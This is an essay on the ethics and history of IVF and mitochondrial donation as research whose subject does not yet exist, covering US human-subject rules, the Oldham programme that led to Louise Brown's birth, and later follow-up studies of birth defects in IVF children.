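# IVF and mitochondrial donation as precedents for research that creates its own subject

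## Research whose subject does not yet exist

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a fertility treatment in which embryologists fertilise an egg in the laboratory and a doctor places the resulting embryo in a womb. The first IVF baby was born in 1978. Mitochondrial donation is a later variant for women who risk passing on diseases caused by faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Embryologists move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg, so the child gets nearly all of its genes from the parents but most of its mitochondria from the donor. The United Kingdom licenses the procedure, and the first births there became public in 2023. Whole-brain emulation would be a computer model meant to reproduce how one particular brain works. Nobody has yet achieved it for a human brain.

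When a doctor transferred the first IVF embryos, the children who would carry most of the risk did not yet exist, so no one could ask for their consent. The same is true of mitochondrial donation, and it would be true of emulating a brain on a computer, if emulations have experiences at all. In each case, calling off the procedure would not spare the person the risk, because that person would then never exist.

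Research ethics developed around subjects who already exist. An investigator explains the study to a patient or volunteer, who can decline, or agree and withdraw later. If the person cannot decide, as with a small child or an unconscious patient, a proxy decides for them and can consider their medical history and interests.

The National Academies' *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* (2016), a report on whether and how US regulators might allow trials of mitochondrial donation, examines the problems that arise when the research subject does not yet exist. In ordinary medicine the patient who takes the risk also stands to benefit, while in much research volunteers accept a risk so that others may benefit. A child born from a trial of mitochondrial donation fits neither pattern, because the child did not volunteer and the benefits go to parents who want a genetically related child and to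 the population, which would have fewer children with serious mitochondrial disease. The child could one day refuse further blood tests and examinations but could never withdraw from the procedure itself. Gene therapy can be just as irreversible, but the patient, or someone acting for a patient who already exists, agrees to it first.

### Who counts as a human subject

US rules give the assumption of an existing person an exact wording. The Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal departments share, covers research that those departments conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a working copy from the Department of Health and Human Services, defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom an investigator does at least one of two things in the course of research:

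- takes information or samples (blood or tissue, for instance) by intervening or interacting with that individual, and then uses or studies them;
- works with private information or samples from which the investigator could readily tell whose they are.

"Intervention" here includes physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and manipulation of the subject or the subject's surroundings for research purposes.

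The couple in a trial of a new fertility technique easily meet this definition. The woman takes hormones and has an operation to collect her eggs; the man gives sperm and usually has genetic tests. An egg donor qualifies for the same reasons as the woman. The future child does not, because it is not yet a living individual. Another part of the same regulations protects pregnant women, fetuses and newborns, but it does not cover an embryo in a laboratory dish. HHS's *§ 46.202 Definitions* (2020) defines a fetus as the product of conception from implantation until delivery, and that embryo has not implanted. The child becomes a living individual at birth, about nine months after the riskiest step, and becomes a human subject when an investigator first takes a sample or opens an identifiable medical record for the study.

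Before approving research under the Common Rule, an institutional review board (IRB) must find that the risks *to subjects* are reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge gained. A board that read this test literally would weigh the woman's risk from egg collection but not the chance that the child is born ill.

*Understanding Risks and Benefits in Research on Reproductive Genetic Technologies* (2007), an article in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, argues that the future child fits the existing definition of a research subject. Investigators manipulate the future child and gather private information about him or her, so on this reading the child meets both conditions of the definition and is a subject like the parents. The article would therefore have committees give full weight to risks to the child. It treats the child's own descendants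 as third parties, and would have committees discount risks to third parties because such risks are harder to foresee and other people's decisions intervene.

That is a sensible result, but it stretches the text. The manipulation is done to an egg or an embryo, and it can be described as manipulation of a living individual only in retrospect, after the birth. The National Academies accept that some of the people affected may not be research subjects under federal regulations, but hold that reviewers should consider the risks to them anyway, with harm to the child as the primary concern. This approach is less strained, but it relies on the reviewers' judgement rather than the definition, so a committee that kept to the letter of the rule could ignore it.

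The rules on consent have a similar gap. The Common Rule allows a "legally authorized representative" to agree on behalf of a prospective subject, wording that suits a patient who has not yet joined a study better than a child who has not yet been conceived. The National Academies, listing the issues that mitochondrial donation raises, put "consent" and "permission" in quotation marks where the risk falls on a child who does not yet exist. They conclude that intending parents would "in essence" be consenting for future children, and add that this could not fully protect those children's interests. After the birth, the usual sequence applies. The parents give permission for each test, the child assents when old enough to understand, and the grown child consents or refuses.

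### How the procedures work

IVF clinics follow much the same steps. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version from Newcastle, the English centre that also carries out mitochondrial donation.

1. The woman takes hormones that make several eggs ripen at once.
2. A doctor collects the eggs from her ovaries, about ten at a time on average in the Newcastle series.
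3. Embryologists fertilise the eggs, either by leaving them in a dish with sperm or, as at Newcastle, by injecting a single sperm into each.
4. The embryos grow in culture, at Newcastle for five or six days, and the embryologists pick out those that are developing well.
5. A doctor transfers one embryo, or occasionally two, to the womb. The clinic can freeze other suitable embryos for later attempts.

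Everything that distinguishes IVF from ordinary conception therefore happens before implantation, a period for which the US definitions have no term. The fourth step also determines which of several possible children will have the chance to be born.

Mitochondrial donation adds a transfer of DNA to this sequence. Mitochondria have their own small genome of 37 genes, called mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA), which a child inherits from the mother. Harmful variants in mtDNA can cause disease of the heart, brain, muscles or eyes, and Hyslop and colleagues estimate that such disorders occur in about 1 in 5,000 births. A cell holds many copies of mtDNA. A person is homoplasmic for a variant if every copy carries it, and heteroplasmic if only some do. Heteroplasmy also refers to the percentage of copies that carry the variant.

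Which treatment makes sense depends on this distinction. In a heteroplasmic woman, the level of the variant differs widely between eggs, so a clinic can often use preimplantation genetic testing (the PGT of the Newcastle title) to find an embryo with a low level and transfer it. Testing cannot help a homoplasmic woman, because all her children inherit the variant in full, although not all of them fall ill. Donation is meant for homoplasmic women and for women whose heteroplasmy is so high that testing is unlikely to find a suitable embryo.

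There are two main ways to do it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders*, a British ethical review from 2012, sets out both. Pronuclear transfer (PNT) comes just after fertilisation:

1. Embryologists fertilise the intending mother's egg and a donor's egg, normally with sperm from the intending father.
2. Each fertilised egg, still a single cell, now holds two pronuclei, small packets that contain the DNA of the egg and of the sperm.
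3. The embryologists take both pronuclei out of the donor's fertilised egg and discard them.
4. They move the parents' two pronuclei into the emptied donor cell and discard what is left of the mother's.
5. The rebuilt embryo grows in culture, and a doctor transfers it to the womb as in IVF.

Maternal spindle transfer (MST) makes the exchange before any sperm is involved:

1. Embryologists take the spindle, the structure that holds the chromosomes in a ripe egg, out of the donor's unfertilised egg and discard it.
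2. They lift the spindle out of the mother's unfertilised egg and place it in the donor's.
3. They fertilise the rebuilt egg.
4. Culture and transfer follow as in IVF.

Pronuclear transfer (PNT) and maternal spindle transfer (MST) differ in timing by only hours. The Newcastle team carried out PNT between 8 and 13 hours after injecting the sperm. But PNT takes apart two fertilised eggs to make one embryo, while MST takes apart only unfertilised eggs. This difference matters greatly to anyone who thinks a fertilised egg already has moral standing.

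Both techniques transfer some of the mother's mitochondria along with her nuclear DNA, and the mtDNA in them is known as carryover. In the early Newcastle experiments described by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, carryover in PNT embryos averaged less than 2 per cent. That share can later rise, which is called reversal. Hyslop and colleagues report that in about a fifth of the embryonic stem cell lines grown from mitochondrial donation embryos, the mother's mtDNA completely replaced the donor's, for reasons that remain unclear. This figure comes from cultured stem cells rather than children, and it does not translate into a rate of disease. It does mean that a good test result on an embryo cannot establish how much of the mother's mtDNA the child will end up with.

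Whole-brain emulation has no clinical protocol to describe. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, gives the aim as copying the function of a biological nervous system into software. In outline that would take three stages:

1. Scan. Researchers record the structure of one person's brain in enough detail to show its cells and the connections between them. The methods that now resolve single connections work on preserved tissue cut into very thin slices, so the scanned person would probably have died first.
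2. Reconstruct. Software traces the cells and connections through the images, and researchers build a model in which each part has an estimated behaviour.
3. Run. A computer calculates how the activity of the model changes from moment to moment, with some substitute for the signals that a body would send. Each such period of computing is a run.

If anyone comes into being here, it happens at the third stage. Unlike an embryo transfer, that stage can be repeated, since researchers could stop a run, restart it from the same point, or compute several at once. The definition of a human subject fits this case even less well than the other two. A scanned person who has died is no longer a living individual, and the Common Rule's drafters had no reason to consider whether a running model could be one. On a literal reading, the first run of a human emulation might involve no human subject.

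### The non-identity problem

If reviewers set aside the wording of the rules and ask only whether the procedure would harm the person it creates, they meet the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a poor start with lasting bad effects, though the child's life is still well worth living. Most people would say that she should have waited some years, when she could have given a child a much better start. But a child conceived years later would have come from a different egg and sperm, and would have been a different person. For the child she actually has, the alternative was never to exist. If harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, she has not harmed her child,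 and it is hard to say whom her decision wronged. *Understanding Risks and Benefits in Research on Reproductive Genetic Technologies* states the same argument for research. A child whom a study brings into existence could only have existed as a research subject, so on this reasoning even a child born with a defect that the method caused is no worse off.

### What to ask of each case

In 2002, twenty-four years after the first IVF birth, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, published a report on human cloning. In connection with that report, its members said they lacked comprehensive knowledge of what assisted reproduction and embryo research involved, what risks they carried, and how they were overseen. Whatever one makes of Parfit's argument, those gaps are a good guide to the facts one needs about any procedure of this kind.

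- What did the people in charge know beforehand? The evidence can come from animals, or from human eggs and embryos that no one intends to place in a womb. It has a price. The National Academies concluded that protecting the children of a first trial would probably require researchers to create human embryos solely for study.
- Who agreed, and to what? Parents and donors can accept risks to themselves. What they can accept for a future child is less clear, and so is what a scanned person could accept for an emulation.
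- Who reviewed the plan, and could they have stopped it? Sometimes nobody does. Doctors may regard a new reproductive technique as innovative treatment and not as research, in which case, as *Understanding Risks and Benefits in Research on Reproductive Genetic Technologies* notes, they may never write a protocol or go before an IRB. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind the US rules, holds that radically new procedures should become the object of formal research at an early stage.
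- Whom did researchers follow afterwards, and for how long? For mitochondrial donation the National Academies expected checks in infancy and early childhood to find gross anomalies and developmental problems. Effects on fertility might not show before sexual maturity, and late-onset disease could take decades. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wanted consent to follow-up to be a mandatory part of the parents' consent to a trial. The National Academies thought that families had an ethical duty to stay in such a study but no legal one, and that parents, and later the children themselves, must remain free to leave it.

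## The Oldham programme and the first IVF birth, 1969–1978

Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in Oldham, near Manchester, on 25 July 1978, after nearly ten years of work by Robert Edwards, Patrick Steptoe and Jean Purdy. Edwards was a Cambridge physiologist with a doctorate in genetics and no medical qualification. Steptoe was a gynaecologist at Oldham General Hospital and a British pioneer of laparoscopy, in which a surgeon looks inside the abdomen through a thin telescope. Purdy, a trained nurse, joined Edwards's laboratory in 1968. Bourn Hall's *Professor Edwards campaign for NHS support for IVF revealed in archive* quotes a later letter from Edwards to Oldham's health authority, in which he wrote that Purdy had "contributed as much as I did to the project".

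The team left 21 notebooks and 571 loose pages of research notes, dating from January 1969 to August 1978. Kay Elder and Martin Johnson used them to reconstruct the programme in *The Oldham Notebooks*, a 2015 series of papers. Johnson had been one of Edwards's first two doctoral students, so this is an insider's account, but its counts come from records the team made at the time.

### Human eggs and animal evidence

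Johnson (2011), in *Robert Edwards*, shows that Edwards originally wanted human eggs to study how chromosome errors such as the one behind Down syndrome arise, and that infertility became a higher priority for him only after he met Steptoe in 1968. In the early 1960s, the director of the National Institute for Medical Research in London, where Edwards then worked, banned research on human IVF there. Edwards left and continued the work elsewhere.

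For years Edwards could not get sperm to fertilise human eggs in the laboratory, because sperm normally finish maturing inside the woman's body. In 1968 Barry Bavister, a graduate student in the same laboratories, found that a more alkaline fluid raised fertilisation rates in hamsters. Edwards tried it on human eggs, and it worked. He, Bavister and Steptoe made modest claims when they published the results in *Nature* in 1969. Of 56 eggs, 18 showed signs of fertilisation, and only two of those had the two pronuclei that normal fertilisation should produce.

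Those eggs came from ovarian tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, and had ripened in a dish. The *Nature* paper warned that embryos from such eggs would probably have problems. In rabbits and other species, almost all the embryos from eggs ripened in a dish had died after a few cell divisions. But when hormone injections had started the ripening inside the mother, researchers had obtained full-term rabbit fetuses. Edwards and Steptoe therefore switched to giving women hormones and collecting the ripening eggs by laparoscopy. By 1971 they had grown embryos to the blastocyst stage, a hollow ball of about a hundred cells that is ready to implant. The chromosomes of these embryos seemed normal, according to the obituary *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)*.

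The wider animal record was patchy. *Species Choice and Model Use*, a history of research on human development, dates the first convincing live births from IVF to 1959, when the biologist M. C. Chang reported them in rabbits. Successes in rodents followed, but attempts in livestock and non-human primates failed. So when the Oldham team began considering transferring embryos to women, they had good evidence that IVF could produce live young in a small laboratory mammal, but no such evidence from any species close to humans. Researchers could detect gross malformations in a rabbit litter, but could learn little from it about slower and subtler effects on a human child.

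### The Medical Research Council's refusal

Edwards and Steptoe approached the Medical Research Council (MRC), then Britain's main funder of medical research, in 1970 and applied formally in February 1971. According to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, the proposal's clinical aims were to relieve some cases of infertility and perhaps eventually to prevent the birth of children with certain inherited disorders. The MRC rejected the application about two months later.

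Johnson, Franklin and colleagues (2010), in *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support*, found from archival records that Edwards and Steptoe had considerable support at first. The MRC had recently opened a Clinical Research Centre at Northwick Park Hospital in London and was struggling to recruit good people in reproductive medicine. Its director offered Edwards and Steptoe posts there, with staffed laboratories and 20 research beds. Edwards declined because he preferred Cambridge and wanted a long-term grant there.

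In a summary for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, the historians call this decision ill-advised. Edwards did not understand why the MRC had been so keen, or how much harder it would be to win funding as an outside applicant. Cambridge had no academic department of obstetrics and gynaecology. Local consultants were reportedly hostile to Steptoe's arrival, and the university's new clinical school was backing a different reproductive scientist. The clinical plan was also awkward, as Steptoe would divide his time between a hospital post in Newmarket and the research, which would have its clinical base in a large house near the Cambridge laboratories. Some referees worried about the safety of patients so far from hospital support.

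Their other objections went to the research itself:

- They feared that IVF embryos might be abnormal and that transferring them could lead to the birth of deformed babies. They wanted studies in primates first.
- With one exception, they thought it much more important to limit fertility than to treat infertility. Medical Xpress' *Why the MRC didn't fund research* (2010), a press release on the archival study, notes that this was in line with government policy.
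- They regarded the proposal as experimentation and not as a possible treatment, and so they set a high bar for safety.
- They disapproved of the way Edwards and Steptoe discussed the work in the media. One referee wrote that the publicity had antagonised a large number of Edwards's colleagues, "of whom I am one".

Only one referee raised the moral status of the embryo, which would later dominate public argument.

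Two of these objections are more closely related than they look. Most of the referees did not regard infertility as a serious medical problem, so they saw little benefit to patients to weigh against the risks. Johnson points out that the distinction between treatment and experiment was also sensitive at the time. People remembered the Nazi medical experiments, and the recent book *Human Guinea Pigs* had caused public disquiet about research on patients. A funder that placed more value on relieving infertility could have held the same evidence about embryos to a lower standard.

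According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, an online reference work, Edwards and Steptoe argued that monkeys were a poor model for human IVF because the animals did not respond to fertility drugs and their eggs were difficult to fertilise in the laboratory. Their argument fits the record of failures and explains why the primate evidence was missing, but it does not replace that evidence. If monkeys could not stand in for women, the first human transfers would also be the first real test of IVF in a primate.

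The programme continued after the refusal. *The Oldham Notebooks* (Johnson and Elder, 2015) traces the money that replaced the grant to three main sources: the Ford Foundation, which had long funded Edwards's laboratory work; the management committee of the Oldham hospital; and Lillian Lincoln Howell, a donor who gave through the American Friends of Cambridge University. Accounts of IVF often describe this funding as private, which is mostly right, but the hospital's committee belonged to the National Health Service, so one part of the public sector was helping to pay for work that another had refused to fund. In 1974 the head of the MRC set out its policy on human IVF at a press conference, and that effectively ruled out MRC support for the next five years.

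### Transfers, pregnancies and losses

The team set up a small laboratory and clinic at Dr Kershaw's, a cottage hospital near Oldham, and used it from June 1971. Edwards and Purdy travelled there from Cambridge, a round trip of about 12 hours. Steptoe had at most eight or nine beds in one wing, which a doctor who assisted him remembered as a "maternity ward in waiting". *The Lecture, 1979* (Kisby Littleton, Bewley and Drife, 2023), an annotated edition of a talk Edwards and Steptoe gave about their results, dates the first embryo transfers to December 1971.

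For more than three years the transfers produced nothing beyond a few positive hormone tests. Many scientists doubted that they would ever produce more. Edwards's obituary describes a 1974 congress where he showed photographs of his cultured embryos, and an eminent Cambridge professor remarked afterwards that they were all dead.

The first confirmed pregnancy, in 1975, was ectopic, meaning that the embryo had implanted in a fallopian tube. Such a pregnancy cannot produce a baby and can endanger the woman's life. Edwards and Steptoe reported the case in *The Lancet* the next year; the woman is patient 38 in the notebooks. According to *The Evolving Concept of Poor-Prognosis for Women Undertaking IVF*, Steptoe came to advise removing the fallopian tubes or clipping them shut before IVF. This would lower the risk of another ectopic pregnancy, but it would require more surgery and end any chance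 the woman still had of conceiving naturally.

Much of the work in these years was trial and error with hormones. Drugs that ripened several eggs at once seemed to disturb the second half of the menstrual cycle, when the womb has to be ready for an embryo. *The Evolution of In Vitro Fertilization Practices in Saudi Arabia*, in its opening history of IVF, describes how the team tried one more drug between February and July 1977 and then gave up hormone treatment late that year. They waited instead for the single egg a woman releases naturally. They collected urine every two or three hours to catch the rise in the hormone that triggers ovulation, and Steptoe operated just before the egg was due.

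Four pregnancies followed, two of which ended in miscarriage. Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, and six months later Grace Macdonald had a son, Alastair, at Stobhill Hospital in Glasgow (Fertility Network UK, 2025).

The notes to the 1979 lecture contain some evidence of how the team monitored these pregnancies. They refer to sensitive hormone tests, including a urine test that could detect both the surge before ovulation and an early pregnancy. The passage on Lesley Brown also includes a chromosome result, which the printed version of the lecture corrected to XX, the female pattern. A chromosome test can detect Down syndrome and similar conditions, one of the dangers that had interested Edwards from the start, but it would miss malformations with other causes.

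Elder and Johnson (2015), in *The Oldham Notebooks*, give the full sequence for 1969 to 1978:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Women treated | at least 282 |
| Cycles in which the team planned to collect eggs | 495 |
| Cycles that went ahead to laparoscopy | 457 |
| Laparoscopies with a recorded outcome | 436 |
| Laparoscopies that yielded eggs | 388 |
| Cycles with a recorded attempt at fertilisation | 331 |
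| Cycles with recorded embryos | at least 167 |
| Attempted embryo transfers | 112 |
| Possible biochemical pregnancies (a hormone signal only) | up to 11 |
| Clinical pregnancies | 5 |
| Live births | 2 |

About one woman in 140 had a baby from the programme. For each birth, there were 56 attempted transfers and more than 220 laparoscopies. The five clinical pregnancies were the ectopic one in 1975 and the four later ones. The Progress Educational Trust summary and the press release both report two births from seven pregnancies. Neither explains the count of seven, which may include some of the hormone signals.

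Two critics at the time, Andre Hellegers and Richard McCormick, put the loss at "about 200 transferred embryos" before the success with Lesley Brown. Their essay is cited in a paper appended to *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), in which the US government's Ethics Advisory Board considered whether federal money should support IVF research. The notebooks' figure of 112 does not refute their estimate, because it counts attempts at transfer, not embryos, and a transfer after hormone treatment could involve more than one embryo. But the 112 include at least one transfer later than Lesley Brown's, so the earlier ones would have had to average nearly two embryos each to reach 200. That is possible, but the totals do not establish it.

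The relevant number depends on the moral question. Someone who thinks an early embryo deserves protection will want to count all the embryos lost, including those the team never transferred. For the risk to a future child, the better figure is the 112 transfers, since each was an attempt to create a child by a method whose effects on children nobody knew.

### What the women knew, and who reviewed the work

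The women also faced risks. The notebooks begin in January 1969, and the first embryo transfers came almost three years later. Before then, a woman who underwent laparoscopy for egg collection could not have had a baby as a result. She might still have hoped that the research would help her later. Whether she agreed on that basis, or believed that she was already receiving treatment, depends on what Edwards and Steptoe told her.

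Johnson and Elder (2015), in the *Oldham Notebooks* paper on ethics, looked for the answer in six kinds of evidence:

- what Edwards and Steptoe published from 1970 onwards;
- the archives of two professional associations, and Edwards's correspondence with the Ford Foundation;
- the minutes of Oldham General Hospital's ethics committee;
- letters from Edwards to prospective patients;
- interviews with one patient and with colleagues;
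- the way the team managed individual cases.

*The Oldham Notebooks* concludes that Edwards and Steptoe were strongly aware of the ethical issues, and that the evidence suggests they were honest with patients about their realistic chances. But it also concedes that there is no decisive evidence that the team put its ethical aspirations into practice. This caution is right, since much of the evidence comes from the investigators themselves and only one of at least 282 patients was interviewed.

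At least one woman has given a very different account. BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, describes a memoir in which a Ms Crashley accuses Steptoe of removing one and a half of her ovaries without her consent and ruining her health. This is one person's allegation, written more than 40 years after the events, and BioEdge notes that the memoir is not an academic work. Still, it points to a limit of the notebooks, since a surgeon's record of an operation does not show what the patient thought she had agreed to.

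Consent in this period could also rest on little information without anyone thinking it improper. Some of the ovarian tissue that Edwards received around 1968 came from a US Air Force hospital at South Ruislip, near London. The gynaecologist there told Johnson that all the patients had consented to the use of their tissue for research, but that nobody had told them what the research was.

The hospital's ethics committee was a new kind of body. Hedgecoe (2009), in *A Form of Practical Machinery*, traces the British system to a 1967 Royal College of Physicians report on how institutions should supervise the ethics of clinical investigations. The health ministry circulated the report to hospitals in 1968. The early committees had no statutory basis, and some had little to do. The one at the National Institute for Medical Research closed in 1970, partly for lack of work.

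A committee on this model covered clinical investigations on patients, and at Oldham the patients were the women. Its existence does not show that anyone examined the risk to a child. No national body licensed the work. The MRC's referees did consider what might happen to a child, but they had no authority over Oldham beyond refusing to fund it.

### Two readings of a healthy child

Louise Brown and the programme's second baby were both healthy, but two healthy births did not prove that the MRC's referees had been wrong to fear deformed babies. The MRC changed course soon afterwards, on what the historians call "surprisingly thin evidence".

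Two healthy births were very thin evidence that IVF was safe. If IVF had left one child in ten with a serious abnormality, a rate few doctors or parents would have accepted, two healthy babies in a row would still have been the most likely result, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Even if the risk had been one in two, the team would have had a 25 per cent chance of seeing two healthy babies. The births ruled out only the worst fear, that IVF could not produce a healthy child. A healthy newborn also could not show whether some problem would appear later in childhood. The Ethics Advisory Board evidently thought the matter still open in 1979, since the papers it collected include one on a primate model of developmental risk after IVF and another on how to assess the risk of abnormalities in humans.

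The stronger defence of Edwards and Steptoe rests on what they knew before the birth, not on its outcome. They had the live rabbit births as evidence. When the animal evidence suggested that eggs ripened in a dish gave bad embryos, they stopped relying on such eggs. The human embryos they grew had reached the stage of implantation and looked normal. They were also right, whatever the outcome, to object that the referees gave infertile people too little weight. In 1971 Edwards called comments about overpopulation "highly unjust to such an underprivileged minority".

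The opposing view is that the first transfers were a gamble with someone else's life, which no good result could justify afterwards. The American ethicists Leon Kass and Paul Ramsey were among those who objected to risking a child not yet conceived. The view is right that a healthy birth in 1978 cannot justify a transfer in 1971 if the evidence at the time was too weak. But the word "gamble" unfairly suggests that the team had nothing to go on, and no amount of animal work could have removed all the uncertainty from the first human birth. The disagreement was over how much evidence was enough, and whether a primate study was feasible when IVF in primates kept failing.

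The referees were reasonable to ask for more evidence in 1971, when nobody could put even a rough figure on the risk to a child. Refusing support altogether was a poorer decision. The MRC could not stop Edwards and Steptoe, who carried on in a cottage hospital, and it gave up its best chance to shape their work. It could have attached conditions to a grant, covering patient care, what the women were told, and checks on any children.

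The MRC announced its change of policy in its annual report for 1978/79 and became a strong supporter of research on human IVF and human embryos. Medical Xpress notes that the MRC did not fund research to follow up IVF pregnancies.

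## What the follow-up of IVF children has found

After 1978, information about IVF children at first came mainly from the clinics that had treated their parents. A clinic could report how many of its babies had a malformation, but it had few babies and usually no comparison group of naturally conceived children examined by the same doctors in the same way. *The Periconceptional Environment and Cardiovascular Disease* traces the first report of a link with heart defects to Lancaster and colleagues, who found four IVF children with transposition of the great arteries, a condition in which the two main arteries leaving the heart are swapped. Four cases of a rare defect were a reason to investigate further but could not show how large the risk was.

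### From clinic records to national registers

Better evidence came from countries that already recorded every birth. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden give each resident an identity number, which researchers can use to join birth registers to national registers of fertility treatment (Westvik-Johari, Håberg and colleagues, 2023, *The challenges of selective fertility and carryover effects in within-sibship analyses*). Health registers add later diagnoses, and *Assisted Reproductive Technologies and Offspring's School Grades by Maternal Education*, a Norwegian study, added school results. The families do not have to attend follow-up appointments, and the comparison group is everyone else born in the country.

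Researchers in Britain and France had to assemble their data differently. Purkayastha, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2024), in *Perinatal health in a cohort of children conceived after assisted reproduction*, linked the treatment register of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the UK fertility regulator, to birth registrations and hospital admissions. They began with births in 2002, the first year maternity staff in England could obtain a baby's health service number in the hospital. Before then, a number could take six weeks to arrive, which made the links poor enough to undercount deaths. In France, Rios, Herlemont and colleagues (2024), in *Medically Assisted Reproduction and Risk of Cancer Among Offspring*, used health insurance records and counted a child as born after treatment if conception fell within 21 days of a recorded procedure.

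Large controlled studies came long after IVF had become routine. *Perinatal outcome in children born after assisted reproductive technologies* lists the main meta-analyses of birth defects, which pool the results of several smaller studies. The earliest, from 2004, covered about 6,000 children. Norway alone registered 9,100 births from assisted reproduction between 1985 and 2002, so the number born worldwide by then must have been many times the number in the meta-analysis. By 2024 the world total had passed 9 million.

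Intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), the single-sperm method that the Newcastle clinic uses, became common before its risks were well measured. It dates from 1992 and helps men whose sperm are too few or too weak to fertilise an egg unaided. In the 2004 meta-analysis, the 3,948 ICSI children had 1.33 times the risk of a birth defect of naturally conceived children, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.95. After twelve years, the pooled data were still compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to nearly double. Yet among the British children born between 2002 and 2009 whom Purkayastha and colleagues studied, more came from ICSI (22,199) than from IVF without it (21,283).

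### How many children a study needs

Suppose that 3 per cent of naturally conceived children have a major birth defect, and researchers want to know whether IVF doubles the rate to 6 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling if it is real (the study's power). The standard formula gives the number of children in each group:

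n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.03)² ≈ 745

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. The middle bracket measures how far the two observed rates would vary by chance. The study therefore needs about 750 IVF children and 750 others. Because the difference between the rates is squared, the numbers rise steeply when the effect is smaller or the defect rarer:

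| Rise to detect | Children in each group |
|---|---|
| 3% to 6% | about 750 |
| 3% to 4% | about 5,300 |
| 0.26% to 0.35% | about 59,000 |

The middle row is close to the effect that later studies of birth defects found, and the last row uses Nordic rates for severe heart defects. Comparison with a register of millions of naturally conceived children reduces the number of IVF children needed in the last row to about 34,000, still far more than any clinic could supply. Mitochondrial donation, with a handful of births, has far fewer children than even the first row requires.

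The statistician James Schlesselman made calculations of this kind in 1979, in a paper for the Ethics Advisory Board, less than a year after Louise Brown's birth. He took his expected rate from an American project that had followed about 56,000 pregnancies. In that project, 8.5 per cent of births had a major malformation detectable by the first birthday, under a broad definition that included inguinal hernias. If IVF raised this rate to 13 per cent, a study of 100 IVF births would have only a 32 per cent chance of detecting the increase. For a 90 per cent chance, researchers would need about 500 births.

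Schlesselman's formula assumes that the natural rate is already known, so researchers need to count only the IVF children. To detect a rise from 3 to 6 per cent with 80 per cent power, they would need only 254. He warned that this reduction in sample size was partly illusory, because nobody could be sure that the women used to estimate the natural rate resembled women having IVF. If researchers measured both groups, they would need four times as many children in total by his method, or about 500 in each group. That is still fewer than 750, because his formula leaves out the extra chance variation that comes with the higher rate.

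The American project also showed how easily a small follow-up study could go wrong. Doctors had recognised only a little over a third of the malformations at birth, so a check in the delivery room would miss most of them. Although the twelve hospitals followed the same protocol, the share of births with only a major malformation ranged from 4.0 to 9.3 per cent. A clinic that compared its own babies with another hospital's could therefore wrongly conclude that their risk was doubled.

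Schlesselman was less worried about chromosomes. He estimated that of every 1,000 embryos that implant with a chromosome abnormality, only five to seven survive to a live birth. Even if IVF doubled the number of such embryos, it would add two or three affected children per 1,000 births. Most of the harm would fall on women, who would have more miscarriages and need more attempts. This reasoning does not cover malformations with other causes, such as most heart defects.

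### Birth defects

Meta-analyses now consistently find that birth defects are more common after assisted reproduction, the term most studies use for IVF with or without ICSI. The increase among singletons (children who are not twins or triplets) is usually between 30 and 70 per cent. A 2017 analysis of 77,630 singletons from assisted reproduction found defects in 5.7 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent of singletons conceived naturally, a difference of 18 children in every 1,000.

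The largest study of heart defects, the most common kind of birth defect, is *Congenital heart defects in children born after assisted reproductive technology*, by Sargisian, Petzold and colleagues. They examined 7.7 million live births in four Nordic countries, 171,735 of them after assisted reproduction, and counted diagnoses made before birth or, in every country but Norway, up to the first birthday. Major heart defects occurred in 1.84 per cent of the children born after assisted reproduction and 1.15 per cent of the others. After adjustment for factors such as the mother's age, the odds of a major defect were 36 per cent higher after assisted reproduction. Severe defects occurred in 0.35 per cent of the children born after assisted reproduction and 0.26 per cent of the others. For every 1,000 children, assisted reproduction was associated with about seven more cases of a major defect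 and about one more of a severe defect.

Some of this excess comes from twins. *Assisted Reproductive Techniques and Risk of Congenital Heart Diseases in Children* reports that, in a cohort of 507,390, assisted reproduction raised the odds of a heart defect by 70 per cent, but by only 9 per cent once the researchers separated out the effect of twin pregnancies. The remaining 9 per cent could have been chance. The excess that twins don't explain is larger in the Nordic data. The European Society of Cardiology's account of that study, *babies born after fertility treatment have higher risk of heart defects*, gives a rate of 1.62 per cent for singletons from assisted reproduction, compared with 1.15 per cent for all naturally conceived children, including some twins.

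Excluding twins makes sense when the question is how laboratory procedures affect an embryo. But most twins in these studies exist because a doctor transferred more than one embryo, so their extra risk should count when the question is how the whole treatment affects children. Clinics can reduce this risk more easily than the treatment's other risks, by transferring one embryo at a time.

The effect of the parents' infertility is harder to isolate. Ulla-Britt Wennerholm, who led the Nordic study, noted that the risk was similar for IVF and ICSI and for fresh and frozen embryos, and suggested that some factor might underlie both infertility in parents and heart disease in their babies. That is plausible, but all these methods also involve fertilising an egg and growing an embryo in a dish, so the risk would also be similar if those steps caused the disease.

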